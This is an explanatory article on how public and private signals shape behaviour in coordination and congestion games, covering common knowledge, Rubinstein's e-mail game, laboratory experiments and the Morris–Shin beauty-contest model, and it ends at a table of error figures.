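# Public and private signals in coordination and congestion games

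## What a signal is, and why it matters who else sees it

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a signal is information that a player receives before acting. Only one player sees a private signal, while every player sees a public signal and knows that all the others see it too. The difference matters only when people's choices depend on what others will do. It can matter a great deal to depositors deciding whether to leave their money in a bank, investors following a central bank's announcements, or commuters listening to the same traffic report, because each of them has to consider how the others will respond to the news.

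The question comes up in two kinds of game. In a coordination game, players gain by acting alike, like friends who want to end up in the same café. In a congestion game, they gain by spreading out, like drivers on a road network. Economists have built theories of both and tested them on people in laboratories, and recent congestion experiments have also used AI agents as players.

### The two-road game

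Suppose N commuters drive every morning from the same suburb to the same business district, each taking one of two identical roads, A and B. All the drivers choose at once, without seeing the traffic, and a road that carries n of them takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. A nearly empty road takes about 20 minutes and a road with everybody on it takes 100. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) used this version of the game to compare AI agents with people.

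If the drivers split evenly, both roads take 60 minutes. With 50 drivers, anyone who switches becomes the 26th driver on the other road, which then takes 61.6 minutes, so nobody gains by switching. The even split is therefore an *equilibrium*, a pattern of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own choice.

It is also the best the drivers can do as a group. Let p be the share of drivers on road A. They each spend 20 + 80p minutes, and the remaining share, 1 − p, spend 20 + 80(1 − p). Weighting each time by the share of drivers who experience it gives the mean travel time:

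p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − 1/2)²

The squared term is the time that an uneven split adds to the average driver's trip. It is zero at an even split and grows slowly at first, then fast. With 50 drivers, a 30:20 split adds only 1.6 minutes, while a 47:3 split adds about 31. A lopsided split is even worse for drivers on the crowded road. At 47:3 their trip takes 95.2 minutes, and if just one of them switched roads, that driver would need only 26.4.

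An even split requires somebody to decide which 25 drivers take which road. Without such an arrangement, each driver might flip a fair coin. The share of heads in N flips has a variance of 1/(4N), and 160 times that is 40/N, so the mean travel time is 60 + 40/N minutes, or 60.8 for 50 drivers and 62.0 for 20. Coin flipping is also an equilibrium, because when all the others flip coins, a driver expects equal numbers of them on each road and has no reason to prefer either. With 50 drivers, coin flipping adds less than a minute to the mean travel time of an even split, which leaves a traffic report little room to improve on it.

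### One driver learns something, then everyone does

Suppose that yesterday 30 of 50 drivers took road A, which took 68 minutes, and 20 took road B, which took 52. Nobody timed the trip, so a driver can learn about the split only from a report. This morning one driver who took A yesterday receives a tip, a message naming the road that was less crowded last time. The other 49 don't know about the tip and will repeat yesterday's choices out of habit. If the driver switches to B, it will have 21 drivers and take 53.6 minutes, so following the tip saves the driver 14.4 minutes.

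Now suppose a radio station broadcasts the same tip to all 50 drivers. It is not an equilibrium for all of them to follow it, or for all of them to do the opposite. If everyone follows the tip, B takes 100 minutes, while a driver who stayed on A would be alone there and arrive in 21.6. So a driver who expects the others to follow the tip should stay on A. But if all 50 reason this way, A takes 100 minutes, and each driver would have done better to follow the tip.

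The message and the roads are the same in both stories, but the listener should expect a different number of other drivers on B. If m others take B, a driver who joins them spends 20 + 80(m + 1)/N minutes, against 20 + 80(N − m)/N on A. With 50 drivers, B is the better choice when the expected value of m is below 24.5. The lone recipient could expect m to be 20, as it was yesterday, because nobody else had a reason to change. After the broadcast, yesterday's count is no longer a safe guide, since everyone who hears the message may react to it. Five drivers moving from A to B would make the two roads equally fast, and a sixth would make B slower, but the broadcast gives all thirty drivers on A the same reason to move.

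The tip was useful to the lone driver only because the other drivers tended to repeat their choices from the day before. If they had chosen by coin flip each morning, yesterday's count would have had no bearing on today's traffic, and the driver could have ignored the tip even when no one else saw it.

### States, signals and precision

Yesterday's count is evidence about the other drivers, not the roads. Most of the theory deals instead with uncertainty about the *state*, a fact about the world that affects payoffs and that players do not know for certain, such as a road's capacity or a bank's health. In the two-road game, the state could be whether overnight roadworks have added 16 minutes to road A. *Public Signals in Network Congestion Games* (2022) has a model of this type, in which each road's travel time includes a fixed amount that depends on the state. Players start with the same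 probabilities for the possible states and know the rule an informed sender uses to turn the true state into a message. When the message arrives, they revise their probabilities and choose equilibrium routes based on them.

News about a state need not lose all its effect on behaviour when it becomes public. If only one driver on A hears of the roadworks while traffic is split 25:25, moving to B cuts that driver's trip from 76 minutes to 61.6. If all 50 drivers hear of them, the equilibrium has 20 drivers on A and 30 on B, and both roads take 68 minutes. The announcement should still shift traffic, but only five of the 25 drivers on A should move to B.

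Signals are seldom exact. Morris and Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) writes the state as a number θ and a public signal as y = θ + η, where η is a random error that is the same for everyone. Player i's private signal is xᵢ = θ + εᵢ, where the error εᵢ is independent of everyone else's. *Precision* is one divided by the variance of the error, so higher precision means a more accurate signal.

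A driver who wants only to estimate the delay on road A, and has only two signals to go on, should weight each by its precision. Suppose the radio puts the delay at 18 minutes, with a standard error of 2, and the driver's own glimpse of the roadworks suggests 8 minutes, with a standard error of 4. The precisions are 1/4 and 1/16, so the radio gets four times the weight of the glimpse, and the best estimate is 16 minutes. The calculation is the same whether a signal is public or private. Morris and Shin similarly note that more information generally benefits a decision maker who acts in isolation, whether or not others share it. Once other people's actions matter, the radio report has a second use that the glimpse lacks, because it is also evidence of what everybody else has just heard.

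### Meeting a friend

In a coordination game, that second use works the other way. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) imagines two co-workers riding home on the same bus, separated by the crowd. An acquaintance on the pavement shouts to both of them to come and have a drink. Each would enjoy that but cares mainly about the other's company, and when the doors open they must decide separately whether to get off.

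To make the comparison with the roads easier, suppose that getting off together is worth 3 to each, staying on together is worth 2, and ending up apart is worth 0 (these numbers are not Chwe's). If one of them thinks the other will get off with probability q, getting off is worth 3q on average and staying on is worth 2(1 − q), so getting off is better when q is above 2/5. Both getting off is an equilibrium, and so is both staying on. Both may hear the shout and still ride home, because neither can tell through the crowd whether the other heard it.

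On the bus, the more likely the other person is to get off, the more attractive getting off becomes. Such choices are called *strategic complements*, and they characterize coordination games. On the roads, B becomes less attractive as drivers expect more traffic there. These choices are *strategic substitutes*, which characterize congestion games. The economists Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer coined both terms in 1985, in work on competing firms.

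Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, observe that a public signal predicts other people's actions better than a private one does. Rational players therefore rely more on public information in coordination games, where they want to match each other, and more on private information in congestion games, where they want to differ.

### Different, identical and public signals

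"Shared information" can mean that everyone has received the same message, or that everyone also knows that everyone else has received it. In a third case, people receive different messages. The two-road game shows the differences between these cases clearly.

Suppose first that each of 50 drivers has a separate source and follows its suggestion. Each source names yesterday's emptier road, B, with probability 0.6, and the sources err independently. On average, 30 drivers take B and 20 take A, and the mean travel time is 62.4 minutes. The errors help because they keep some traffic on A.

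Now a single source, no more accurate than the 50 it replaces, sends its message to every phone, though each driver still believes that nobody else receives it. If they all follow it, all 50 take the same road and spend 100 minutes on it, whether the message was right or wrong. No driver is worse informed about yesterday than before, and none has changed their view of what the others will do, so the whole loss comes from correlation, because the drivers are now all right or all wrong together. Angeletos and Pavan describe the general pattern, in which noise in public information moves everyone's actions in the same direction, while noise in private information scatters them.

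Identical messages are enough to produce that effect, but publicity also changes what the drivers can assume about each other. When they learn that everyone has the same message, none of them can keep assuming that the other 49 will act from habit, so they can no longer calculate the result by holding the others' behaviour fixed. The others may follow the tip, avoid it or start flipping coins, and each driver's best choice depends on which of these they do. The same change in what people know gets the two friends off the bus. If they catch each other's eye as the acquaintance shouts, each has reason to expect the other at the door.

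A public statement can matter even when it contains no news. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives at class knowing that the instructor will be late, and each may think she is the only one who knows. Then one of them mentions it aloud. The students learn nothing new about the instructor, but the fact is now common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

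People behave differently in these cases when real money depends on it. Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker, in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), had pairs of online participants play a butcher and a baker. Each could work alone for a small but certain profit or try to work with the other, making hot dogs and buns, for a larger one. The experimenters varied how the players learned what working together would pay. According to Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), about 15 percent tried to work together when they learned the payoff privately and were told nothing about what their partner knew. About 50 percent did when they knew their partner also had the information, and 85 percent did when a loudspeaker announced it to both.

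The experimenters told these players who knew what. Outside a laboratory, people have to work that out from what they see, and they do so fairly well. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) showed 57 participants cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee in a library. When the guards stood in full view of each other, 89.5 percent of participants agreed that "they both know that they both know" would hold however many times one repeated it. When bookshelves hid the guards from each other, 17.5 percent still agreed. The correct figure for the hidden guards is zero, so a minority mistook the same signal received privately by both guards for a public one. A driver who made that mistake would expect a crowd to react to a message even though each recipient knows only that they received it themselves.

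In the butcher and baker experiment, a coordination game, publicity pushed nearly all participants the same way. Pinker reports a companion experiment with strategic substitutes in an excerpt from *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows…* (2025), published by Behavioral Scientist. Participants played merchants in a marketplace whose owner sometimes needed one of them to do a chore at the cost of half that day's earnings. If nobody volunteered, everyone lost the whole day's earnings, so volunteering was worth less the likelier it was that someone else would do it. Merchants who heard of the chore privately tended to volunteer. Those who also knew that another merchant had heard of it, and that he thought he was the only one, tended to leave it to him. After a loudspeaker announcement, the rate of volunteering was between these two, much as if people were flipping coins. With five merchants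 instead of two, people volunteered less after the announcement, but group size made little or no difference after a private message.

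## Common knowledge and what falls short of it

### Orders of knowledge

A group has *mutual knowledge* of a fact when every member knows it. It has second-order mutual knowledge when every member also knows that every member knows it, and each further order adds another "everyone knows that". The fact is *common knowledge* when the group has mutual knowledge of it at every order.

One missing order of knowledge can change what people do. An example is a puzzle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a version of one that the mathematician J. E. Littlewood published in 1953. Friends finish a plate of spare ribs, and three of them, Ann, Beth and Carol, have sauce on their faces. Each diner can see every face except her own. The cook announces that at least one face is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone who is messy has wiped her face. Nobody moves at the first or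 second ring, but at the third, all three reach for their napkins.

If only one diner had a messy face, she would see only clean faces and wipe her own at the first ring. If two did, each would see one messy face, notice that its owner had not wiped it at the first ring, and conclude at the second that her own must be messy too. Ann sees two messy faces. If hers were clean, Beth and Carol would have wiped theirs at the second ring. Since they didn't, she knows that hers is messy too.

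The cook's announcement added to what the diners knew, even though everyone could already see a messy face and knew that everyone else could too. Ann could not see her own face. If it were clean, Beth, who could not see hers either, would have to allow that Carol might see only clean faces. So Ann did not know that Beth knew that Carol knew there was a messy face. The announcement supplied this third-order knowledge. Without it, no one could have worked out that her own face was messy, however many times the bell rang.

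### How one event supplies every order

Nobody can think through an infinite list of statements about other people's minds. The philosopher David Lewis addressed this problem in *Convention* (1969), a book about how customs such as languages persist. He looked for a few conditions that imply every statement on the list. Some event must give everyone reason to believe that it happened, that everyone else has reason to believe it happened, and that the fact in question is true. People must also know that they draw conclusions in the same way.

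If the two friends from the bus are side by side when their acquaintance shouts, each hears the invitation and sees the other hear it. The first friend concludes that they are both invited. The first also knows that the second has the same evidence and reasons the same way, and so concludes that the second has worked this out too. The second can reason likewise about the first, and the first can take that into account, so repeating the inference yields statements of every order about what each believes the other believes. Lewis required only that people have reason to believe each statement, even if they never think it. He later regretted the word "knowledge", because people can share such reasons to believe something false.

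Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, gave common knowledge a mathematical definition. Each person's knowledge is represented by dividing the possible states of the world into groups of states that the person cannot tell apart. A person knows a fact if it holds in every state of the group that contains the true one. For two people, common knowledge depends on a larger set of states. This set begins as the first person's group containing the true state. It then expands to include every state that the second person cannot tell apart from one already in the set, then every state that the first person cannot tell apart from one in the expanded set, and so on until there are no more states to add. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state of the final set.

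Aumann used the definition to prove that two people who start with the same probabilities cannot "agree to disagree". If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even when they rest on different evidence. Mutual knowledge of the probabilities is not enough, as Aumann shows with an example of four equally likely states, where the event occurs in states 1 and 4. The first person can tell only whether the state is among the first two or the last two. The second can tell only whether it is state 4.

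Suppose the true state is 1. The first person puts the event's probability at 1/2 and the second at 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. But the second person cannot rule out state 3, where the first would not know whether the second's figure was 1/3 or 1. So the second person does not know that the first knows the second's figure, and the disagreement can last.

The disagreement ends if they speak aloud in turn. When the second person says "one third", both can rule out state 4. The first person then says "one half" again, which rules out state 3, because in that state the first person would now say "zero". The second person is left with states 1 and 2 and moves to 1/2. The first person already knew that the second's figure was one third, but saying it aloud still helped. The second person now knew that the first had heard it, which made the first person's reply informative.

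### Ceremonies, advertisements and networks

Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* that many public ceremonies exist to produce common knowledge. Wedding guests see the couple marry and see one another watching. "You'd never have a wedding by just sending a fax to everybody," Chwe told Postrel in *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities*.

Advertising is one of Chwe's main examples. Some products, such as cars, trainers and beer, appeal to a buyer partly because other people like them. Nyhan (2005) summarises Chwe's argument that makers of these "social goods" pay extra to advertise on popular programmes because viewers know that many others are watching the same advertisement. The Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, provides more of this shared knowledge than any other broadcast, and Apple used it to introduce the Macintosh computer.

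The premium does not prove that viewers reason about each other at every order. Someone choosing a computer may need only a rough sense that it will be popular, which a famous broadcast can give directly. Even animals with no ideas about other minds can coordinate on a public event. De Freitas and colleagues give the example of coral, which evolved to release its eggs and sperm at the full moon. Chwe's account explains why advertisers should pay for publicity, but simpler accounts of viewers' thinking predict much the same prices.

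Chwe's work on protest networks isolates the role of higher-order knowledge better, because it holds the number of willing people fixed. Four people would each join a protest if at least three took part, themselves included. Each knows whether their own contacts are willing, and everyone knows who is in contact with whom. If the contacts form a square, each person is in touch with two others and so knows of three willing people, counting themselves, which meets the threshold. But person 1 doesn't know whether person 3, in the opposite corner, is willing. If person 3 were not, person 2 would know of only two willing people and would stay at home, so person 1 cannot count on person 2 to join. Everyone is in the same position, so nobody protests.

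If the four contacts are instead arranged so that three people all know each other and the fourth knows only one of them, the three can protest, because each knows that the other two are willing and that they know it of each other. The way they are connected gives them common knowledge without any announcement.

### The electronic mail game

Common knowledge needs infinitely many orders of knowledge, and in a game the economist Ariel Rubinstein built in 1989, even a very large finite number is no substitute. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Lizzi and Joanna want to have dinner where their favourite chef, Aldo, is cooking. Aldo works at one of two branches of a restaurant, here called North and South, and only Lizzi learns which. Anyone who sits alone at South has to pay an exorbitant parking fee.

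| Where they go | Aldo at North (probability 0.51) | Aldo at South (probability 0.49) |
|---|---|---|
| Both to North | 2 each | 0 each |
| Both to South | 0 each | 2 each |
| One to each branch | 0 at North, −4 at South | 0 at North, −4 at South |

If both always go to North, they average 1.02 each. If Aldo's location were common knowledge, they could follow him and get 2 every time.

Lizzi and Joanna cannot talk, but Lizzi's computer e-mails Joanna's whenever Aldo is at South. Joanna's computer automatically confirms the message, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Suppose one message in a hundred is lost. Each woman can see how many messages her own computer has sent.

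When Aldo is at South, going to North pays 0 whatever the other does. If the other woman goes to South with probability q, going there too pays 2q − 4(1 − q), which is above zero only when q is more than 2/3. The argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* sets out, then climbs one message at a time:

1. Aldo is at North and Lizzi's computer sends nothing. North can never pay her less than South, so assume she goes there.
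2. Joanna has received nothing. Either Aldo is at North (probability 0.51) or he is at South and the e-mail went astray (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). The first is about 99 percent likely, and in that case Lizzi goes to North. Joanna does the same.
3. Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either that message went astray (0.01) or it arrived and Joanna's confirmation went astray (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25 percent, and it leaves Joanna at step 2, going to North. The chance of meeting her at South is below one half, well short of 2/3, so Lizzi goes to North even though she knows that Aldo is at South.
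4. Joanna has received the first message, but nothing has come back since her computer confirmed it. By the same arithmetic, Lizzi is more likely than not still at step 3 and going to North. So Joanna goes to North.

Every later step repeats the fourth with the names swapped. Both women therefore go to North however many messages get through, just as they would without e-mail.

If each message has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being lost, the computers send 100 messages on average before one disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether anyone whose computer had sent 17 would stay away from South, and suggests that two messages from each side should be plenty. Rubinstein also found the result counterintuitive, and observed that people don't use mathematical induction in everyday reasoning. (The section after next covers how many steps of reasoning people do take.) Ken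 Binmore and Larry Samuelson changed the game so that reading or sending messages lowers a player's payoff. Long chains of confirmations then either go unread or never start.

Other changes to Rubinstein's model make less difference. In *Faulty Communication* (2002), Stephen Morris reached the same conclusion with more realistic message timing, and also when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once.

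### When almost sure is enough

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, approximated common knowledge differently. Rubinstein's players have certainty only up to some order, whereas Monderer and Samet keep every order but relax the certainty. A person *p-believes* a fact if they give it a probability of at least p. The fact is *common p-belief* if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on without end.

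One can check this without going through the infinite list by finding an event that everyone p-believes has happened whenever it happens. If everyone also p-believes the fact whenever the event happens, then the fact is common p-belief whenever the event happens.

Suppose the automatic replies are switched off, so that Lizzi's computer sends one e-mail when Aldo is at South and gets no reply. Consider the event that Aldo is at South and the e-mail arrives. When this happens, Joanna is certain of it because she has the message, and Lizzi gives it a probability of 0.99. Aldo's presence at South is then common 0.99-belief.

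That is enough for them to coordinate on dinner. If Joanna goes to South whenever she gets the message, Lizzi expects 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94 from going there, compared with 0 from going to North. Joanna expects 2 from going to South when she gets the message. If she gets no message, she is about 99 percent sure that Aldo is at North and goes there. This is an equilibrium, with an average payoff of 1.97 for Lizzi and 1.99 for Joanna. Lizzi would still do better by going to South if one message in four were lost.

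So the confirmations stop the friends from coordinating, even though they seem to bring them closer to common knowledge. Without confirmations, Lizzi is 99 percent sure that her message arrived. If she expects a reply and none comes, her confidence falls to just under 50 percent, and a missing reply has the same effect on Joanna one step later. Some reply always goes missing, so Aldo's presence at South is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more, no matter how many messages get through.

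Monderer and Samet also show how the friends might do well with the replies switched on. Suppose they agree beforehand that Lizzi will go to South whenever Aldo is there, and that Joanna will go whenever she has had a message. Lizzi then acts against her interest only when her first message gets no reply, which happens on about one evening in a hundred. Dropping the plan on those evenings would raise her average payoff across all evenings by just 0.01, but on such an evening, keeping to it lowers her expected payoff by about 1. People could keep to the plan out of habit, but not if they reconsidered it every time they looked at the screen.

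### Does anyone have common knowledge?

The e-mail game leaves open the possibility that people get common knowledge from events they witness together. The philosopher Harvey Lederman denied this in 2018. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Alice and Bob look at a toy sailing boat with a mast 300 cm tall. Lederman's argument implies that they lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, though it seems obvious that they have it. People judge heights only approximately, so if the mast looks 300 cm tall to Alice, it could look 299 cm tall to Bob for all she knows. If it did, it could look 298 cm tall to Alice for all Bob knew. Two hundred such steps lead down to 100 cm, and under Aumann's definition a fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every state that such steps reach.

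Daniel Immerman replied in 2021 that people often know of gaps in the possible values that break the chain. If Alice and Bob both knew that thieves had taken every mast between 100 and 300 cm, neither would consider heights in that range possible. On this account, people can have common knowledge in many cases, but it depends on background facts that they can't learn from a glance at the boat.

Lederman does not think the paradox puts coordination in danger. He argues that it arises from assuming that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality, which is convenient in a model but generally false outside it. After one confirmation, Lizzi is certain that Joanna got her message. She should then go to South if she thinks it more than two-thirds likely that Joanna will simply go where Aldo is, without working through the four steps. The philosopher Richmond Thomason objects to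 Lederman's idea of commonsense rationality and wants a closer account of how people deliberate. Lederman's answer and common p-belief make much the same practical prediction, that people can act together when each is confident enough in the other.

### Experiments on acting together

The butcher and baker experiments in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* tested whether people treat common knowledge as a distinct category. Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* reports four experiments with 1,033 people in total. One condition, in which a messenger told both partners, fell between the private message and the loudspeaker announcement. Partners received the same facts about the payoffs from the messenger as from the loudspeaker, so the two conditions differed in what each partner could assume about the other's knowledge.

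The rates the Harvard Gazette gives, about 15, 50 and 85 percent, fit a gradual effect of shared knowledge better than a sharp divide between common knowledge and anything less. Players who reasoned like Rubinstein's would have played safe at any finite order of knowledge and taken the risk only when the loudspeaker was used. Half of these participants took the risk once they knew that their partner had the information. Many more took it with the loudspeaker, so people respond to publicity beyond the first couple of orders, or at least to something that goes with it.

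The experiments could not settle what that something is. De Freitas and colleagues, two of whom worked on the butcher and baker study or its successors, concede that a loudspeaker might trigger an urge to cooperate directly, as the moon does for coral. For their 2026 paper, they therefore asked participants about beliefs. Besides the cartoon study of the two security guards, the paper includes one in which 60 participants read short stories. In one story, a car crashes in front of the garden of two neighbours, Edward and Sally. Either they see the crash together, or Edward sees it and Sally hears about it from a roommate, who tells her that Edward saw it. Participants rated from 1 to 100 how certain they were that Edward held various beliefs.

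Across all the stories, when the two characters witnessed the event together, participants gave Edward's belief that it had happened an average rating of 87.7. The average fell to 76.2 for a belief with two layers (in the crash story, "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash"), but only to 72.5 for one with six. The researchers then showed participants a sentence with 18 layers, far too long to follow, and asked whether such a belief was justified. After a public event, 63.3 percent said it was. So did 23.3 percent when only one of the two characters knew that the other knew, though nothing in those versions of the stories justified the belief. This mistake is easy to make, and two of the three authors made a version of it while designing the studies before the third caught it.

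These answers suggest that people treat a public event as grounds for beliefs of any depth, much as Lewis proposed, without working through each layer. However, participants were judging characters in a story and made no choices that depended on those judgements. The evidence about beliefs and the evidence about choices therefore come from different people doing different tasks.

*Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life*, a 2019 review by De Freitas, Thomas, DeScioli and Pinker, reports the same sensitivity to common knowledge in a wide range of settings, including innuendo, moral condemnation and judgements of charity. But Pinker is also an author of the 2014 and 2026 papers, so the review shows one research group repeating its finding in new situations. Replication by unconnected teams would be stronger evidence.

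### When one helper is enough

Knowing that others know can also make people do less. In the bystander effect, each witness to an emergency is less likely to help when there are more witnesses. Psychologists have traditionally attributed this to diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less responsible when others share the duty. In *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (2016), Thomas, De Freitas, DeScioli and Pinker attribute it to strategy instead.

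In the marketplace game from Pinker's 2025 book, volunteering for a chore costs half a day's earnings, and leaving it undone costs everyone the whole day's. A merchant who believes that no one else has heard of the chore should volunteer. If she knows that one other merchant has heard, and that he thinks he is the only one, she should expect him to volunteer and hold back herself. But suppose he knows she has heard and believes she thinks she is the only one. He will then hold back, and if she knows this, she should volunteer after all. Each added layer of knowledge reverses her best choice, whereas on the bus or in the butcher and baker game it gives both people more reason to do the same thing.

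Common knowledge ends the reversals but gives no one a reason to go first. If all merchants behave alike, then in equilibrium each volunteers with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between volunteering and not. With n merchants, this happens when the chance that none of the other n − 1 volunteers is one half. With two merchants, each volunteers with a probability of 50 percent, and nobody does the chore 25 percent of the time. With five, each volunteers with a probability of about 16 percent, and the chore goes undone 42 percent of the time. Adding merchants makes it less likely that anyone volunteers, even though each cares as much as before about getting the chore done.

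Participants followed the first two steps of this reasoning. *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* reports the classic bystander effect under common knowledge.

Diffusion of responsibility does not easily explain part of this pattern. In a two-person game, exactly one other merchant knows about the chore both after the loudspeaker announcement and when he wrongly thinks that only he knows. If only sharing a duty mattered, people should volunteer equally often in both cases, yet they volunteered more after the announcement. The coral explanation also fails here, because people held back after privately learning what another person knew, with no public event to trigger their response. The participants therefore seem to have worked out what the other person would do, at least for one or two layers.

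## How much weight a shared signal gets

Many decisions are matters of degree, such as what price to charge, how much to invest or how much to plant, rather than yes-or-no choices like getting off a bus or volunteering for a chore. The person deciding often has a public forecast and private evidence that disagrees with it, and must choose a number between the two. Morris and Shin's 2002 model shows where that number should lie when people care about each other's choices as well as the facts.

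### A model with two signals

A very large group of players each choose a number, a, that they want to be close to both the state θ and the numbers the others choose. Morris and Shin took the desire to match others from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared investors to readers entering a newspaper beauty contest. The prize went to whoever came closest to the general preference, so entrants had to guess which faces the others would pick.

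A player's payoff has two parts. The first is a penalty equal to the squared distance between a and θ, multiplied by 1 − r. The second, multiplied by r, is a contest in which players gain by being closer to everyone else's choices than the average player is, and lose by being further away. The choice that maximises the expected payoff is

a = (1 − r)E(θ) + rE(ā)

where ā is the average choice and E stands for what the player expects after seeing both signals. Morris and Shin assume that r lies between 0 and 1. At r = 0, players care only about the state, and as r approaches 1, they care almost entirely about matching each other. If everyone knew θ, they would all choose it whatever the value of r, so the contest affects behaviour only when the state is uncertain.

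As before, the public signal is y = θ + η, with precision α, and a player's private signal is x = θ + ε, with precision β. The errors are independent, and the players have no other information about θ.

### Solving for the weights

One can find the equilibrium by guessing its form and checking when the guess is consistent with everyone's best choice.

1. Suppose every player gives weight k to the private signal and 1 − k to the public one, so that a = kx + (1 − k)y.
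2. In a very large population the private errors cancel out, so the average private signal is θ and the average choice is ā = kθ + (1 − k)y.
3. A player doesn't know θ, but weighting the signals by their precision gives the best estimate, E(θ) = (αy + βx)/(α + β).
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 into the rule for the best choice gives a = (1 − r)E(θ) + r[kE(θ) + (1 − k)y], or a = (1 − r + rk)E(θ) + r(1 − k)y.
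5. The private signal x enters only through E(θ), where its weight is β/(α + β). For the guess to hold, its total weight must be k, so k = (1 − r + rk)β/(α + β).
6. Multiplying out gives k(α + β) = β(1 − r) + βrk, and collecting the terms in k gives k = β(1 − r)/[α + β(1 − r)].

The equilibrium choice is therefore

a = [αy + β(1 − r)x] / [α + β(1 − r)]

Morris and Shin also argue that no other equilibrium exists. Angeletos and Pavan later pointed out a gap in that argument, which one can close by limiting how large or small the choices can be.

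The formula is the ordinary precision-weighted estimate with β replaced by β(1 − r). Players act as if they were only trying to estimate θ but treated their private signals as less precise than they are. Huo and Pedroni, in *A Single-Judge Solution to Beauty Contests* (2020), proved that the same shortcut works much more widely, including when signals arrive over time and when players care about matching only certain others.

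Suppose both signals have a precision of 1. At r = 0, the public signal gets a weight of 1/2. At r = 0.5, it gets 1/(1 + 0.5), or 2/3. If the public signal is 10 and a player's private signal is 6, her choice rises from 8 at r = 0 to about 8.7 at r = 0.5. Her estimate of the state is 8 in both cases, but at r = 0.5 she chooses a higher number because she expects the others to do so. Baeriswyl and Cornand (2015) found in *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests* that people's choices in laboratory versions of the game respond to r and to precision in the predicted directions, but less strongly than predicted.

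### Beliefs about beliefs

The extra weight comes from higher-order beliefs. The player with signals of 10 and 6 estimates the state θ at 8. The others' private signals average θ, so she expects them to average 8. She also knows that the others have all seen the public signal of 10, so she expects their estimates to average 9. By the same reasoning, she expects that the others, on average, expect the average estimate to be 9.5. Each further layer halves the remaining distance to 10. Her private signal matters less at each layer because, unlike the public signal, it doesn't enter anyone else's estimate.

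Morris and Shin show that the equilibrium choice is a weighted average of all these expectations. The player's own estimate of the state has weight 1 − r, her expectation of the average estimate has weight (1 − r)r, the next layer has (1 − r)r², and so on. At r = 0.5, that means half of 8, a quarter of 9, an eighth of 9.5 and ever smaller shares of numbers closer to 10, which add up to the same 8.7. (The next section asks how far people actually follow this kind of reasoning.)

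### When players want to differ

Morris and Shin's main model covers only strategic complements, though they briefly solve a case with substitutes as an extension. Angeletos and Pavan treat both in a single framework, where r can be any number below 1. A negative r means that players want to move away from the average choice. The formula for the weights still applies, but 1 − r is greater than 1, so players give their private signals more weight than precision alone would justify. With both precisions equal to 1 and r = −1, the public signal gets a weight of only 1/3.

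A simplified version of one of Angeletos and Pavan's examples shows why. Many growers must decide how much to plant before they know how strong demand will be. The price per tonne will be θ − ā, where θ is the strength of demand and ā is the average harvest, and growing a tonnes costs a²/2. A grower does best by planting until the cost of one more tonne equals the expected price, which means a = E(θ) − E(ā). If everyone knew θ, each would plant θ/2. Written in terms of that target, the rule is a = 2E(θ/2) − E(ā), so r is −1.

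Suppose the public forecast puts demand at 12 and one grower's own research puts it at 6. If the two are equally precise, her best estimate is 9. She expects the others' research to average 9 as well, and in equilibrium they plant half of (1/3 × 12 + 2/3 × 9), which is 5 tonnes on average. She therefore expects a price of 4 and plants 4 tonnes. Half her own estimate of demand would have been 4.5 tonnes. She plants less than that because her research puts demand below the forecast, so she expects the others to plant too much.

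### When better public information does harm

In Morris and Shin's model, the contest payoffs average to zero across players because one player's gain is another's loss. This leaves only the penalty for missing the state, so the group does best when the mean squared distance between the players' choices and θ is smallest. That happens when each player weights the two signals by precision alone, as at r = 0. At any r above 0, players overweight the public signal, giving it more weight than is best for the group.

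The cost follows from the equilibrium choice. Replacing y with θ + η and x with θ + ε gives the amount by which a player misses the state:

a − θ = [αη + β(1 − r)ε] / [α + β(1 − r)]

On average, η² is 1/α and ε² is 1/β, and the product of the two errors averages zero because they are independent. The mean squared error is therefore

[α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]²

More precise private signals always make this smaller. A more precise public signal has two opposing effects. The signal itself is less noisy, but players also lean on it more heavily, when they were already leaning on it too much. Differentiating the expression with respect to α gives

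[β(2r − 1)(1 − r) − α] / [α + β(1 − r)]³

The denominator is positive, so greater public precision raises the error when α is less than β(2r − 1)(1 − r). This requires r to be above 1/2, and it also requires

β/α > 1/[(2r − 1)(1 − r)]

The product (2r − 1)(1 − r) is largest at r = 3/4, where it equals 1/8. Even at this most favourable value of r, a slightly more precise public signal does harm only if private signals are more than eight times as precise as the public one. The table gives the figures for r = 3/4, with the precision of private signals set to 1.

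| Precision of the public signal | Its weight by precision alone | Its weight in equilibrium | Mean squared error by precision alone | Mean squared error in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no public signal) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
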